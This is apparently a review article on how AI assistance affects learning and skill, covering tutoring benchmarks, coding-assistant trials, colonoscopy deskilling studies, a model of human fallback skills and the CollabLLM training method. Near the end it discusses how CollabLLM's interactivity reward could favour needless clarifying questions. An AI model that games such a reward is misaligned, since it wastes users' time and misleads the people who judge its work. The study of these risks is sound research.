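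*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) covers more subjects, with 1,490 examples from human experts. More than half include an image, such as a photo of a student's handwritten work. Scale Labs, which runs the leaderboard, lists 15,220 marking criteria, covering qualities such as correctness, tone and how well a reply fits the student. None of the leading models tested for the paper met 60% of the criteria for guiding students and diagnosing their difficulties, though much stronger models have come out since. The criteria apply to the models' replies, so even a perfect score would not directly measure whether anyone learned.

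A test in the EDUARDO paper gives some idea of how much of such a score is just style. Macina and colleagues ran several models on TutorMoments, a benchmark built on real tutoring sessions, first with a plain instruction and then with one that stated the marking criteria. The score for rigour, meaning how far the model pushed students to think hard, rose from 0.48 to 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 0.31 to 0.83 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models' knowledge of maths and the simulated student were the same both times, so the low scores under the plain instruction mostly reflected the models' default behaviour. That behaviour matters to an operator who writes short instructions, but it is a style that one paragraph of text can change.

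### From a good reply to retained learning

A tutor's reply succeeds if the student reads it and responds, thinks as a result, solves a new problem alone, and can still solve one weeks later. Each step can fail even if the previous one succeeds. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews 88 studies of conversational AI tutors and records the strongest claim about learners that each study could support.

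| Strongest evidence in the study | Studies |
|---|---|
| A component or a single reply works as intended | 12 |
| The teaching looks good to human or AI raters | 49 |
| It changes what happens next in the task or conversation | 17 |
| Real people learn more | 9 |
| The learning lasts or carries over to new material | 1 |

Many of these studies aimed only to build a component or test a scoring method, so the small numbers at the bottom don't mean the studies failed. But of the 34 studies that tracked a later result of the tutoring, only ten measured human learning.

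Benchmarks and real use differ most visibly in the first step, from the tutor's reply to the student's response. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 9,000 chats from four benchmarks and five chatbots that real students used. A language model rated how far students went along with the tutor, from −1 (the student sets her own agenda) to +1 (the student answers the tutor's questions). The benchmarks averaged between 0.59 and 0.80. Two of the chatbots had instructions to guide students and averaged 0.30 and 0.36, while two without such instructions averaged just below zero. The fifth averaged 0.68, similar to the benchmarks, but its chats had been selected to show effective use.

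Some of the gap arises because students in the benchmarks start from a question the tutor has posed, while real students arrive with their own. Neagu and colleagues also warn against treating every refusal as laziness. A student who has been stuck for hours may be right to want the answer. Benchmarks in which students nearly always cooperate can't test whether a tutor recognizes such cases, and neither can simulated students that never get tired or run short of time.

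Linking the style of replies to later exam scores is harder still. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, examined 14,637 replies that 203 university students received from GPT-4o-mini during an AI course. The model's only instruction was to be a helpful assistant. It gave a complete solution in 55% of replies and an explanation in another 40%, and hardly ever gave only a hint. The researchers then tried to predict scores on three exams taken without AI, using students' earlier grades and the kinds of requests they made. Adding how much help each student had received explained only one or two percentage points more of the variation in scores, and that gain could be due to chance.

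This is weak evidence that the level of help is unimportant, because almost every student got a great deal of help, which left little difference between them to detect, and the help was not randomly assigned. But the study also can't support the benchmarks' assumption that replies with more hints and fewer answers lead to better unaided work. The best support for that assumption still comes from experiments, such as the comparison of GPT Tutor with GPT Base in Turkey.

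Students who engage more don't always learn more. Adak and colleagues cite a tutoring system called Ruffle&Riley that held students' attention better than reading did but produced no significant short-term advantage in learning. Their review also includes a more promising result from Chung and colleagues, who combined an AI tutor with reinforcement learning in a high school for five months. The reinforcement learning program adjusted the difficulty of practice problems to each student's progress, and those students scored higher on an unassisted final exam than students who practiced on a fixed sequence of problems. The program optimized which problem a student should try next, a decision that never comes up in EDUARDO's conversations because each covers only one problem.

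## Software developers learning a new library with an AI assistant

Schools buy AI tutors to help students learn, whereas an employer who gives a developer an AI assistant usually wants working software, and any learning is a by-product of writing it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized trial to measure how much developers still learn when the assistant can write the code. The study came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, where Tamkin works.

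### Two tasks and a quiz

The 52 participants wrote Python at least once a week and had never used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a database. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience.

Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They wrote a timer that prints every second while other functions run, and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Everyone got a short explanation of the Trio concepts involved and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a full solution on request. Participants knew that a quiz would follow, but they were told to finish the tasks as fast as they could, and they earned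 $150 regardless of how well they did.

Participants took a 14-question quiz on seven Trio concepts without AI. The group that had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, an effect size of 0.738. A gap that large would occur about 1% of the time if the assistant made no difference. An effect of this size would move a developer from the middle of the control group to about its 23rd percentile. Shen and Tamkin report a 17% loss, and Anthropic gives averages of 50% for the assistant group and 67% for the control group. These figures imply a slightly larger gap than 4.15 points, which is about 15% of the quiz, but the difference is too small to matter.

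The assistant didn't clearly save time either. People with it averaged about 23 minutes and those without it about 25, a difference well within chance, though four of the 26 without it failed to finish the second task. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant. In the last pilot study, with 20 people, the assistant had saved a good deal of time because developers without it kept getting stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin then added syntax hints for everyone, and most of the advantage disappeared. So the assistant may save more time on routine obstacles than on new ideas.

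The largest gap was in the debugging questions and the smallest in reading code. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, but they have a plausible explanation. The median developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, and the median developer with AI ran into one. Many of the extra errors came from Trio itself. A typical mistake is forgetting "await" before calling an asynchronous function, which leaves the program holding an unfinished operation instead of a result. Somebody who has tracked down that mistake alone has learned one of the things the quiz tested.

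### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people with the assistant by how they had used it.

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
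| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The twelve people in the lower three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the developers without AI. The twelve in the upper three rows averaged 33%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and the better programmers may have chosen differently, so these scores don't establish that asking for explanations protects learning. Someone who asks it to fix her code ten times may do so because she is lost, which would explain both the slow time and the low score. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. Liu and colleagues found a similar split in their fraction experiment, with the same weakness.

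Some people typed out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it. They took longer and scored no better on the quiz, which suggests that thought matters more than the effort of typing.

### A finished task and a missing skill

The participants did what most employers would ask of them. They had a task and a reason to hurry, and the four who let the assistant write everything finished fastest. An assistant that answered their requests for code with guiding questions would have been a bad collaborator.

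The developer is responsible for the code, so she needs to be able to tell when it is wrong. If she can't debug it, she may still approve it, but then nobody is really checking it. The assistant has become a substitute for her, though nobody decided that it should. Shen and Tamkin worry about this happening at companies where people supervise AI that writes code, because the supervisors may have used AI during the years when they would otherwise have learned to find errors.

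Some developers who used AI might have preferred to put in more effort and learn more. About a quarter of all participants left comments, and some in the AI group wrote that they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention to Trio. They wrote this just after a difficult quiz, which probably affected their view.

A developer may never need Trio again, and can learn it if she does. Programmers rely on dozens of libraries they have never studied, and current assistants are much better at debugging than GPT-4o was. Failing to learn a library therefore seems to matter little if she will use it only once. It matters more for a junior developer who uses an assistant with every new library, because she also misses practice at working out why code fails, a skill that should carry over between libraries. Several years of missed practice could amount to never-skilling, though a single missed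 lesson does not. The trial lasted about an hour and tested only Trio, so it can't show whether this happens.

### Coding agents and later tests

GPT-4o answered from a chat window, while a coding agent edits files directly. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more, because developers no longer have to think about what to ask. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with 54 computer science students, who built a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half had the agent, and the rest had a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

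The agent's users built more accurate games in less time, but then scored much lower on questions about their own code (effect size above 0.8). When everyone had to add features using only the chatbot, the agent's users did little better than the rest, although they started from better code. Among the agent's users, initial skill in web programming had no clear effect on the quality of the first game, but it predicted how well they understood it. A manager who saw only the finished games could not have picked out the novices. The students who had used the agent reported understanding their code less well, but still preferred the agent.

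Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, planted errors in code that 35 students, academics and professional developers had just produced. On average, participants worked 20% faster and found 11% more of the errors when they had written the code themselves than when they had generated it with a model. Comprehension fell most clearly among participants who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task. Both experiments measure how well people understand one program. That understanding is narrower than a skill, but a code reviewer needs it too.

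All these tests took place within minutes of the work. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) followed 55 participants for two days. Those with AI did better on the coding tasks (89% against 69%) but remembered less at the end of the session, and the gap was the same 48 hours later, when 41% of the AI users could not recall a single line of their code, compared with 4% of the others. The AI users had also worked for less time, about half as long on one task, so some of the loss may come from stopping early.

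### Consultants who learned nothing measurable

Other evidence on adults at work is less discouraging. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran a trial with 573 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, of whom 487 finished, and reported it in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*. Most had little or no coding experience. One group got ChatGPT and some training in using it, while the control group got training in Stack Overflow and other public resources that data scientists use. Each person then attempted two of three 90-minute data science tasks, which ChatGPT could help with but not solve alone.

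Consultants using ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher on coding than those without it, 20 higher on statistics and 17 higher on prediction. ChatGPT users who could already code a little did about as well as professional data scientists on coding and statistics. When everyone later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, the two groups did equally well. Wiles and colleagues compare the model to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it.

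The consultants knew about as much as the control group afterwards, whereas the developers in the Trio trial had fallen behind. The consultants' test may account for some of the difference, because it had only five questions on general matters, such as the chance of three heads in three coin tosses, while the Trio quiz covered concepts that people had needed minutes before. A test closer to the consultants' tasks might have found a loss or a gain. The consultants who had used ChatGPT did get worse at judging what it could do, which a supervisor needs to know. After the tasks, they were more likely than the control group to believe that it could solve problems that were beyond it.

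### Customer-support staff when the system went down

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a firm that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during chats, and the worker decided what to send. Workers resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Novices and weaker workers became faster and did better work, while the best workers became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomized experiment at the online retailer Alibaba, found much the same pattern. Customer ratings rose most for the weakest staff and fell for the strongest, whose customers were also more likely to come back with the same problem.

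Brynjolfsson and colleagues used software outages to check whether the novices had learned anything. During these outages, which lasted minutes or hours, staff had to work without the software's suggestions. Workers who had used it for only a month were then hardly faster than before they had it, but those who had used it for three months were clearly faster.

This evidence is encouraging but rough. Outages are rare and don't happen at random, and the estimates are noisy. They also measure only how long chats lasted, not whether the customers got good answers.

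The workers who had followed the most suggestions from the start improved during outages, while those who had often ignored the assistant showed no improvement. The Trio trial had roughly the opposite result, with the people who took the most from the assistant learning the least.

A likely reason is that a suggested reply is an example of the skill. The worker reads it, sends it, sees how the customer reacts, and gets a similar customer the next day. Finished code is an example of a working program, but developers learn debugging mostly from broken programs. *Learning not cheating* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) supports the idea that AI can teach by example. Adults who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool wrote better ones afterwards, although people asked to predict the result had expected the opposite.

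Repetition probably matters too. The support staff had months of similar chats, and their gains had not yet appeared after one month, so a one-hour trial would have missed them. No experiment has separated these explanations. Doing so would take a trial in which developers use an assistant on the same kind of problem for several months and then work without it.

### What usage records leave out

Fan argues that AI companies' records of millions of conversations can't answer the question studied in the 52-person trial. The largest public collection, Anthropic's Economic Index, draws on more than four million conversations and classes about 57% of use as "augmentation", in which person and model work together, and 43% as "automation". Such records include the task, the style of the exchange and the output, but not what the person could do alone before or afterwards. Fan calls this the stock–formation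 gap, because the data cover the use of existing skills much better than the formation of new ones.

The style of an exchange is also a poor guide to learning. In the Trio trial, the two people who had the assistant write code and then asked about it averaged 86% on the quiz, while the four who only had it write code averaged 39%. Their conversations looked almost the same, and a program that classified them by whether the user had asked for finished code would put all six together.

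Output produced with AI is also a poor guide to how much someone has learned. In Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiment, people's results with AI systematically overstated how well they did later without it.

The records also come mostly from skilled work. Fan matched the Anthropic data to 670 American occupations and found that average exposure to AI was 12–13% in occupations that require a degree and under 1% in those that require little preparation. Many of the people in the data are probably using skills they learned years ago, though the data don't show who is learning something new.

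A few platforms record results because they rate their users. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records suggested heavier reliance on AI generally improved more slowly, but this link disappeared among those who had reached the elite student contests ICPC and IOI. Codeforces doesn't enforce any ban on AI, so its ratings may include some AI help. However, among ICPC contestants who had joined the site in the AI era, a larger shift towards the AI-reliant pattern went with better results when AI was forbidden. A practice record that suggests reliance on AI therefore doesn't by itself show whether someone is learning. People who qualify for the ICPC are unusual, though, and they chose their own practice habits.

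Fan proposes to close the gap by linking people's usage records, with their consent, to tests they take without AI, immediately and after a delay. Some participants would get answers from the model, and others would get hints or feedback on their own attempts. Fan expects the effects to be small, perhaps 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, so the study would need thousands of people. It would also need to keep individual results from anyone who grades the participants. A workplace version would need the same safeguard, because a developer whose manager could read her results would have good reason to hide what she doesn't know.

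### Help that leaves something to learn

An assistant can leave room for learning without refusing requests or lecturing. If a developer asks for a function that retrieves records, the assistant can write it and offer, in one line, to explain why a missing record doesn't stop the rest of the program. At the start of the project, it might ask her once whether she will have to maintain the code herself, and remember her answer. If she will, she could have it write the routine parts and leave the error handling to her. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), 61 developers wanted this arrangement, in which AI does the parts of a task that don't build the skill they want to learn.

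Offering an explanation is the easiest of these to build and probably the least effective. Balepur and colleagues' agent already summarized its work and showed each edit for approval, but its users still understood less. Students who accepted edits automatically were among those who understood least. None of these experiments tested whether asking a single question about goals has any effect.

*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested the effect of making novices explain AI-generated code before they could use it. The 78 participants, all students or recent graduates of coding courses, had 90 minutes to build a web application for choosing university courses. One group worked without AI, and another used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely. A third group used the same model but had to explain in their own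 words how each block of generated code worked before the editor would accept it. GPT-4o scored each explanation from 1 to 5, and participants who scored below 3 got guiding questions and another try. Sankaranarayanan then removed the AI, planted a bug in everyone's application and gave them half an hour to fix it.

| Group | Time to build (minutes) | Application's test score | Fixed the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
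| No AI | 88 | 65% | 18 of 26 |
| Free use of AI | 48 | 92% | 6 of 26 |
| AI with required explanations | 65 | 89% | 16 of 26 |

The explanations added about 16 minutes and preserved most of the developers' ability to repair the program. Among the free users, the six who fixed the bug had each asked the model for explanations about four times, while the others had rarely asked for any. This fits the pattern in the Trio trial.

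However, the experiment probably overstates the design's benefit. The editor's standard question asked how the code handled "state updates", meaning how the application keeps its stored data and its display in sync. The planted bug broke this process, so participants had in effect rehearsed the test. The benefit might have been smaller with a bug somewhere else. The extra time spent looking at the code may also have helped, regardless of what participants wrote about it.

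In the third group, 72% at first found the requirement annoying or an obstacle. It is a tutor's rule built into a collaborator, which is reasonable for novices. Working developers should be able to decide whether to turn it on, and for which parts of a project.

Less intrusive designs exist. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (2024) describes one called Lead-and-Reveal, in which the learner says what the next step of the program should do, gets feedback, and then sees the code for it. *Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype, SHIELD, that avoids interrupting the developer at all. It runs alongside a coding agent and reads the agent's stated reasons for each change. In the paper's example, a payment system retries failed messages at fixed intervals, and the agent fixes it by making it wait longer after each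 failure and vary the delay at random. SHIELD checks its record of what the developer already knows and, if this idea seems new to her, puts a question about it in a side panel for her to answer whenever she likes. If her answer shows a gap, she gets a short lesson and later a check on whether she remembers it.

This accommodates developers on a deadline, but they may ignore the panel, as happened with Khanmigo in Tennessee. Mehra and colleagues have not yet tested SHIELD on users. Anthropic and OpenAI offer learning modes that developers can switch on, but as of mid-2026 Fan had found no published evaluation of whether people learn more with any of them.

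## Endoscopists before and after AI-assisted colonoscopy

The developers in the Trio trial were learning something new, but experienced professionals may lose a skill they already have. The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible camera through the patient's large bowel to look for polyps, or growths on its lining. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so removing them helps prevent it.

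*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI polyp-detection system in late 2021. The system marks suspected polyps on the doctor's screen during the examination. The doctor decides what each mark shows and what to do about it, so the system is a collaborator.

### The fall in unassisted detection

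The centres belonged to a larger trial in which the system was on some days and off on others. So Budzyń and colleagues could compare 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the system arrived with 648 that the same doctors performed without it in the three months after it arrived. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It fell from 28.4% before the system arrived to 22.4% afterwards on days when doctors worked without it. The data are consistent with a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

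Nobody can count the adenomas a doctor misses, but a doctor who finds them much less often than another doctor with similar patients is probably missing some. Patients of doctors with low detection rates are also more likely to develop bowel cancer later. Healio (2025) reports on a different Polish study, in which an improved detection rate was associated with less cancer only for doctors who had started below 26%. The average detection rate in the four centres Budzyń and colleagues studied fell from above 26% to below it, though they have no data on later cancers.

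With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies. That is slightly below their rate before the AI arrived, though the difference could be chance. The AI appears to add about three points only when colonoscopies with and without it are compared within the three months after its introduction. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomized trials of such systems may also overstate the benefit, because using AI on other patients may have made the doctors in those trials worse without it.

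The journal's accompanying comment called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling (quoted in Healthcare in Europe, 2025). A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, looked for direct evidence that medical AI causes deskilling and found only this study.

### Other explanations

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects the main objections. One is that the endoscopists examined different patients before and after AI was introduced. The later patients were slightly younger (median age 59 against 62), which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men (45% against 38%), which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the estimate.

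The adjustment can't cover everything, though. The reason for the examination was missing from the records in 37% of cases. Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study period rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected the result.

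They also had no data on withdrawal time, the time the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back out, and they list this as a limitation. Shorter times would have suggested less careful inspection, but would not have shown whether the AI or something else had made the doctors hurry.

With only 19 doctors, a few people can move the average. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. The researchers say that most doctors did too few procedures for reliable individual figures. They also acknowledge that the rates fell most at the two centres where they started highest, which may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. But rates also fell at the two centres with lower starting rates, where regression to the mean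 should have raised them.

The last objection is that other measures did not clearly decline, which Margondai and colleagues find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by about a fifth (from 0.54 to 0.43), as did the detection rate. The count varies more between patients, so the same proportional drop was not statistically significant. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall. These are rare enough that the true rate could have changed by almost half in either direction, but if the doctors did get worse, they probably missed mostly less dangerous growths.

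In a letter published under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and focus on other things, such as making sure the camera shows the whole bowel lining. This would be harmless if doctors and AI together did better than doctors had done alone, but in Poland they did not.

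Three of the Polish study's researchers replied to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents. They called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real. They said nothing more about the mix of patients or withdrawal times.

Even if the effect is real, lack of practice is a poor explanation for it. The doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, and only a few months had passed. By contrast, Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The Polish doctors may have searched less actively once they were used to a system that pointed things out. Budzyń and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, and cite an experiment in which doctors moved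 their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI. A habit like that might be easier to reverse than the loss of a skill.

### Norwegian doctors after the AI was removed

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested whether any change lasts. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

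| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the AI. Their 36.3% afterwards looks like lasting improvement, but it mostly reflects who was still doing procedures. Three of the seven, all with below-average rates at the start, did 25 or fewer in the last phase. Once the analysis accounts for differences between doctors, almost nothing remains of the gain. (Trainees elsewhere did seem to benefit: Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found better quality measures in the later colonoscopies of doctors who had trained with AI.)

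For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with anything from a lasting loss of about five points to a gain of about two. This makes a large, lasting loss of skill less likely than the Polish study alone suggested. It doesn't rule out a temporary loss, because the Polish doctors did worse without AI during a period when they were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI.

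The Norwegian trial might have missed a loss for other reasons too. Its experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The measure also leaves out polyps under 5 millimetres, which may be the ones that doctors who rely on AI stop noticing. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so ordinary improvement over time could have hidden some decline.

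A Japanese study came closer to the Polish conditions. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed doctors for three years at a centre where half the examination rooms had AI. The doctors' detection rate in the rooms without AI did not decline, although three years is long enough for doctors to improve for unrelated reasons.

More worryingly, doctors in the study found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate without the AI as with it, as Henry and East (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. They suggest that the AI draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues answer that the numbers were small (31 cancers against 16) and that the patients probably differed in ways they hadn't measured. They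 also doubt that the AI made much difference to whether doctors saw the cancers, because these averaged about 2 centimetres across.

A lasting loss of skill among experts now looks less likely than it did in 2025. It is still unclear whether doctors pay less attention on their days without AI, as the Polish results suggest.

### When the AI should show what it has found

If doctors wait for the AI's marks instead of searching, one remedy is to make them look first. This is easy with a still image such as an X-ray, because the radiologist can record what she sees before the software shows its findings. In colonoscopy, the camera keeps moving, so the system would have to delay its mark for a second or two, or show it only when the doctor was about to move past a suspected polyp.

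A short delay would also let the system record how often the doctor reacted to a polyp before the mark appeared, so the clinic would learn how well she searches without switching the AI off for any patient. But the polyp might slip out of view during the delay, and the doctor would still know that a mark was coming. Budzyń and colleagues cite a study of breast X-rays in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support, so a delay may not restore a full search. According to the review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, the field has reached no consensus on the best way for doctors and AI to work together.

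A tutor that withholds an answer takes up more of the learner's time, but the learner gets the benefit. If a colonoscopy system delays marking a polyp so that the doctor can practice finding it, the patient bears the risk of a missed polyp for the benefit of the doctor's other patients. That is hard to justify if the delay causes even a few misses. Until someone tests a delay and finds it harmless, the system should mark a polyp as soon as it detects one.

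### The price of practising without AI

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, either in routine work or on a simulator. They also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. Separate tracking is worthwhile because a single combined figure would hide a decline like the one in Poland. The case for scheduled practice is weaker, because the Polish doctors already worked without AI on many days and their detection rate fell anyway. Mori told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling.

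How much switching the AI off harms patients depends on how much it helps. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports that the detection rate at 42 American veterans' facilities rose from 50.7% to 54.9% after they received AI, while it fell slightly at facilities without it. If the AI caused the whole rise, then for every hundred colonoscopies a doctor does without it for practice, about four patients leave with no adenoma found when the AI would have helped find one. But heise online's *Colonoscopy study* reports a randomized trial in German private practices where AI brought experienced doctors no measurable gain. Those doctors could practice without AI with little harm to patients, but they also have little reason to use it.

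When doctors practice on patients, those patients bear the burden of practice that will mostly benefit others. If doctors practice on a simulator instead, the hospital pays for the equipment and the doctors' time. That seems fairer, provided that searching a simulated bowel keeps doctors good at searching real ones.

### When a human fallback is worth keeping

Employers in any field face a similar choice when an AI system does most of a task and a person takes over if it fails. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model this choice over two periods. The AI completes a share α of the work correctly when it functions, and it fails with probability π. When it fails, the worker does the job alone and completes a share *s*, which is smaller than α. The employer chooses her engagement *h*, from 0 to 1, meaning how much of the work goes through her while the AI is functioning.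 Expected output is

(1 − π)[α − δ*h*(α − *s*)] + π*s*

Here δ is how strongly her involvement affects the result. Since she is worse than the AI, involving her lowers output now. But it also affects her skill in the next period:

*s*(next) = *s* + (1 − π)[*h*(φπ + γ) − γ](α − *s*)

The constants φ and γ set how fast she learns from involvement and how fast she loses skill without it. Her skill stays level when *h* = γ ÷ (φπ + γ). In an illustration, Singh and colleagues use φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3. With those values, she needs an engagement of 0.57 to preserve her skill if the AI fails 45% of the time, and 0.92 if it fails 5% of the time. So when the AI is more reliable, she must be more engaged to keep a skill her employer needs less often.

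To see when keeping the skill pays, compare the two effects of a small increase in *h*. Today's output falls in proportion to δ, and next period's skill rises in proportion to φπ₁ + γ, where π₁ is today's failure rate. The other factors are the same on both sides and cancel. The extra skill matters only if the AI fails next period, which has probability π₂, and the employer discounts the future by a factor β. Leaving wages aside, practice pays if

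β(φπ₁ + γ)π₂ > δ

With the illustration's values of β = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the left side is 0.076 for an AI that fails one time in five, so practice is worthwhile. For an AI that fails one time in ten, it is 0.033, and the employer does better to let the skill go. In the full model, a more skilled worker also earns more, which raises the threshold for practice to be worthwhile. Nobody has measured these constants for a real job, so the exact cut-off means little. A more useful result is that α has dropped out, so the employer has a reason to abandon the fallback if the AI fails less often, but not if it only does better work when it functions.

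Colonoscopy differs from this model in two ways that strengthen the case for keeping the skill. In the model, everyone knows when the AI has failed, and the worker then takes over. But when a detection system misses a polyp, no mark appears, so a doctor who is waiting for marks doesn't know that she should take over. She has to keep searching throughout the procedure. The model also includes only the employer's losses, while the harm from a missed adenoma falls on the patient, perhaps years later.

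Workers can also leave for another employer. Singh and colleagues show that if workers care little about how much skill a job builds, competing employers do less to keep them in practice than a single employer would. If workers care a lot, employers may offer practice to attract them. When employers do this, they favour the more skilled workers over those furthest behind. A hospital that pays for simulator sessions may be training doctors who will leave for another hospital, which is an argument for professional bodies to require the sessions and share the cost.

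Workers can reasonably let a skill go when the tool's failures are rare and obvious and the work can wait. A clinic whose patient-booking software breaks down can usually wait for a repair, so its staff don't need to practise booking by hand. The accountants' forgotten routines may also have mattered little if their firm could restore the system within a day.

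## CollabLLM and the training of a model to share a task

Unlike a polyp detector, a language model that shares a task often has to work out what its user wants, because people leave things out of their requests and sometimes start before they know what they need. The model can guess or ask. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method that rewards a model for asking when the answer will improve the finished work.

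### Why a model guesses

In one example from the CollabLLM paper, a user asks for a Python function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model writes it immediately and adds steps the user didn't request, such as converting the text to lower case and deleting common words like "the". The user objects, but the final function is still wrong. The CollabLLM model first asks which word-splitting tool to use and how to handle errors, and its function passes every test.

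As with tutors, training on approval tends to favour the model that answers at once. Wu and colleagues used a language model as a rater, and it scored the reply with a complete function above the reply that asked the user a question. Scoring the code didn't favour the question either, because both replies got zero: one contained wrong code and the other contained none. The benefit of the question appeared only after the user had answered it.

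### Scoring a reply by what follows it

CollabLLM scores each reply by how the rest of the conversation is likely to go:

1. The model writes several candidate replies to the same message.
2. A second language model plays the user, and the conversation continues for up to two more turns. This happens three times for each candidate.
3. A program scores the simulated conversations and averages the scores for each candidate.
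4. Training makes the candidates with higher averages more likely.

The simulated user knows the goal, such as a finished article, but the model has to find it out. To imitate real people, the simulated user has instructions to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes and spend little effort. The reward for a reply *m* is

reward(*m*) = E[*S* − min(λ*T*, 1) + *J*]

E means the average over the simulated continuations. *S* measures the final result, for example whether the code passes its tests. *T* is the number of tokens the user has to read and write, and λ sets the penalty per token, with the total penalty capped at 1. *J* is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how interactive the assistant was.

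Suppose the model can either write the word-splitting function immediately or ask a question first. The paper sets λ to 0.0005 for code. If the model writes the function, the final code passes in one of the three continuations, the user handles 1,600 tokens on average, and *J* averages 0.3. The reward is 0.33 − 0.80 + 0.30 = −0.17. If it asks, the code passes in two of the three, the user handles 1,100 tokens on average, and *J* averages 0.7. The reward is 0.67 − 0.55 + 0.70 = 0.82, so training makes the model more likely to ask.

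Now suppose the request was clear, so the code passes every time either way. Writing it immediately takes 600 tokens and asking first takes 800. Without *J*, writing immediately scores 0.7 and asking first scores 0.6. With the same values of *J* as before, asking first scores 1.3 and writing immediately scores 1.0, even though the question only wasted the user's time. A careful judge might not reward a needless question, but there is a risk that it would, because its instructions give top marks to an assistant that asks all the relevant questions.

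CollabLLM's reward also doesn't measure what the user can do afterwards. It depends on what the user and model produce together, regardless of who does the work, whereas EDUARDO's reward for tutors depends on what the student can do alone.

### Tests with simulated and real users

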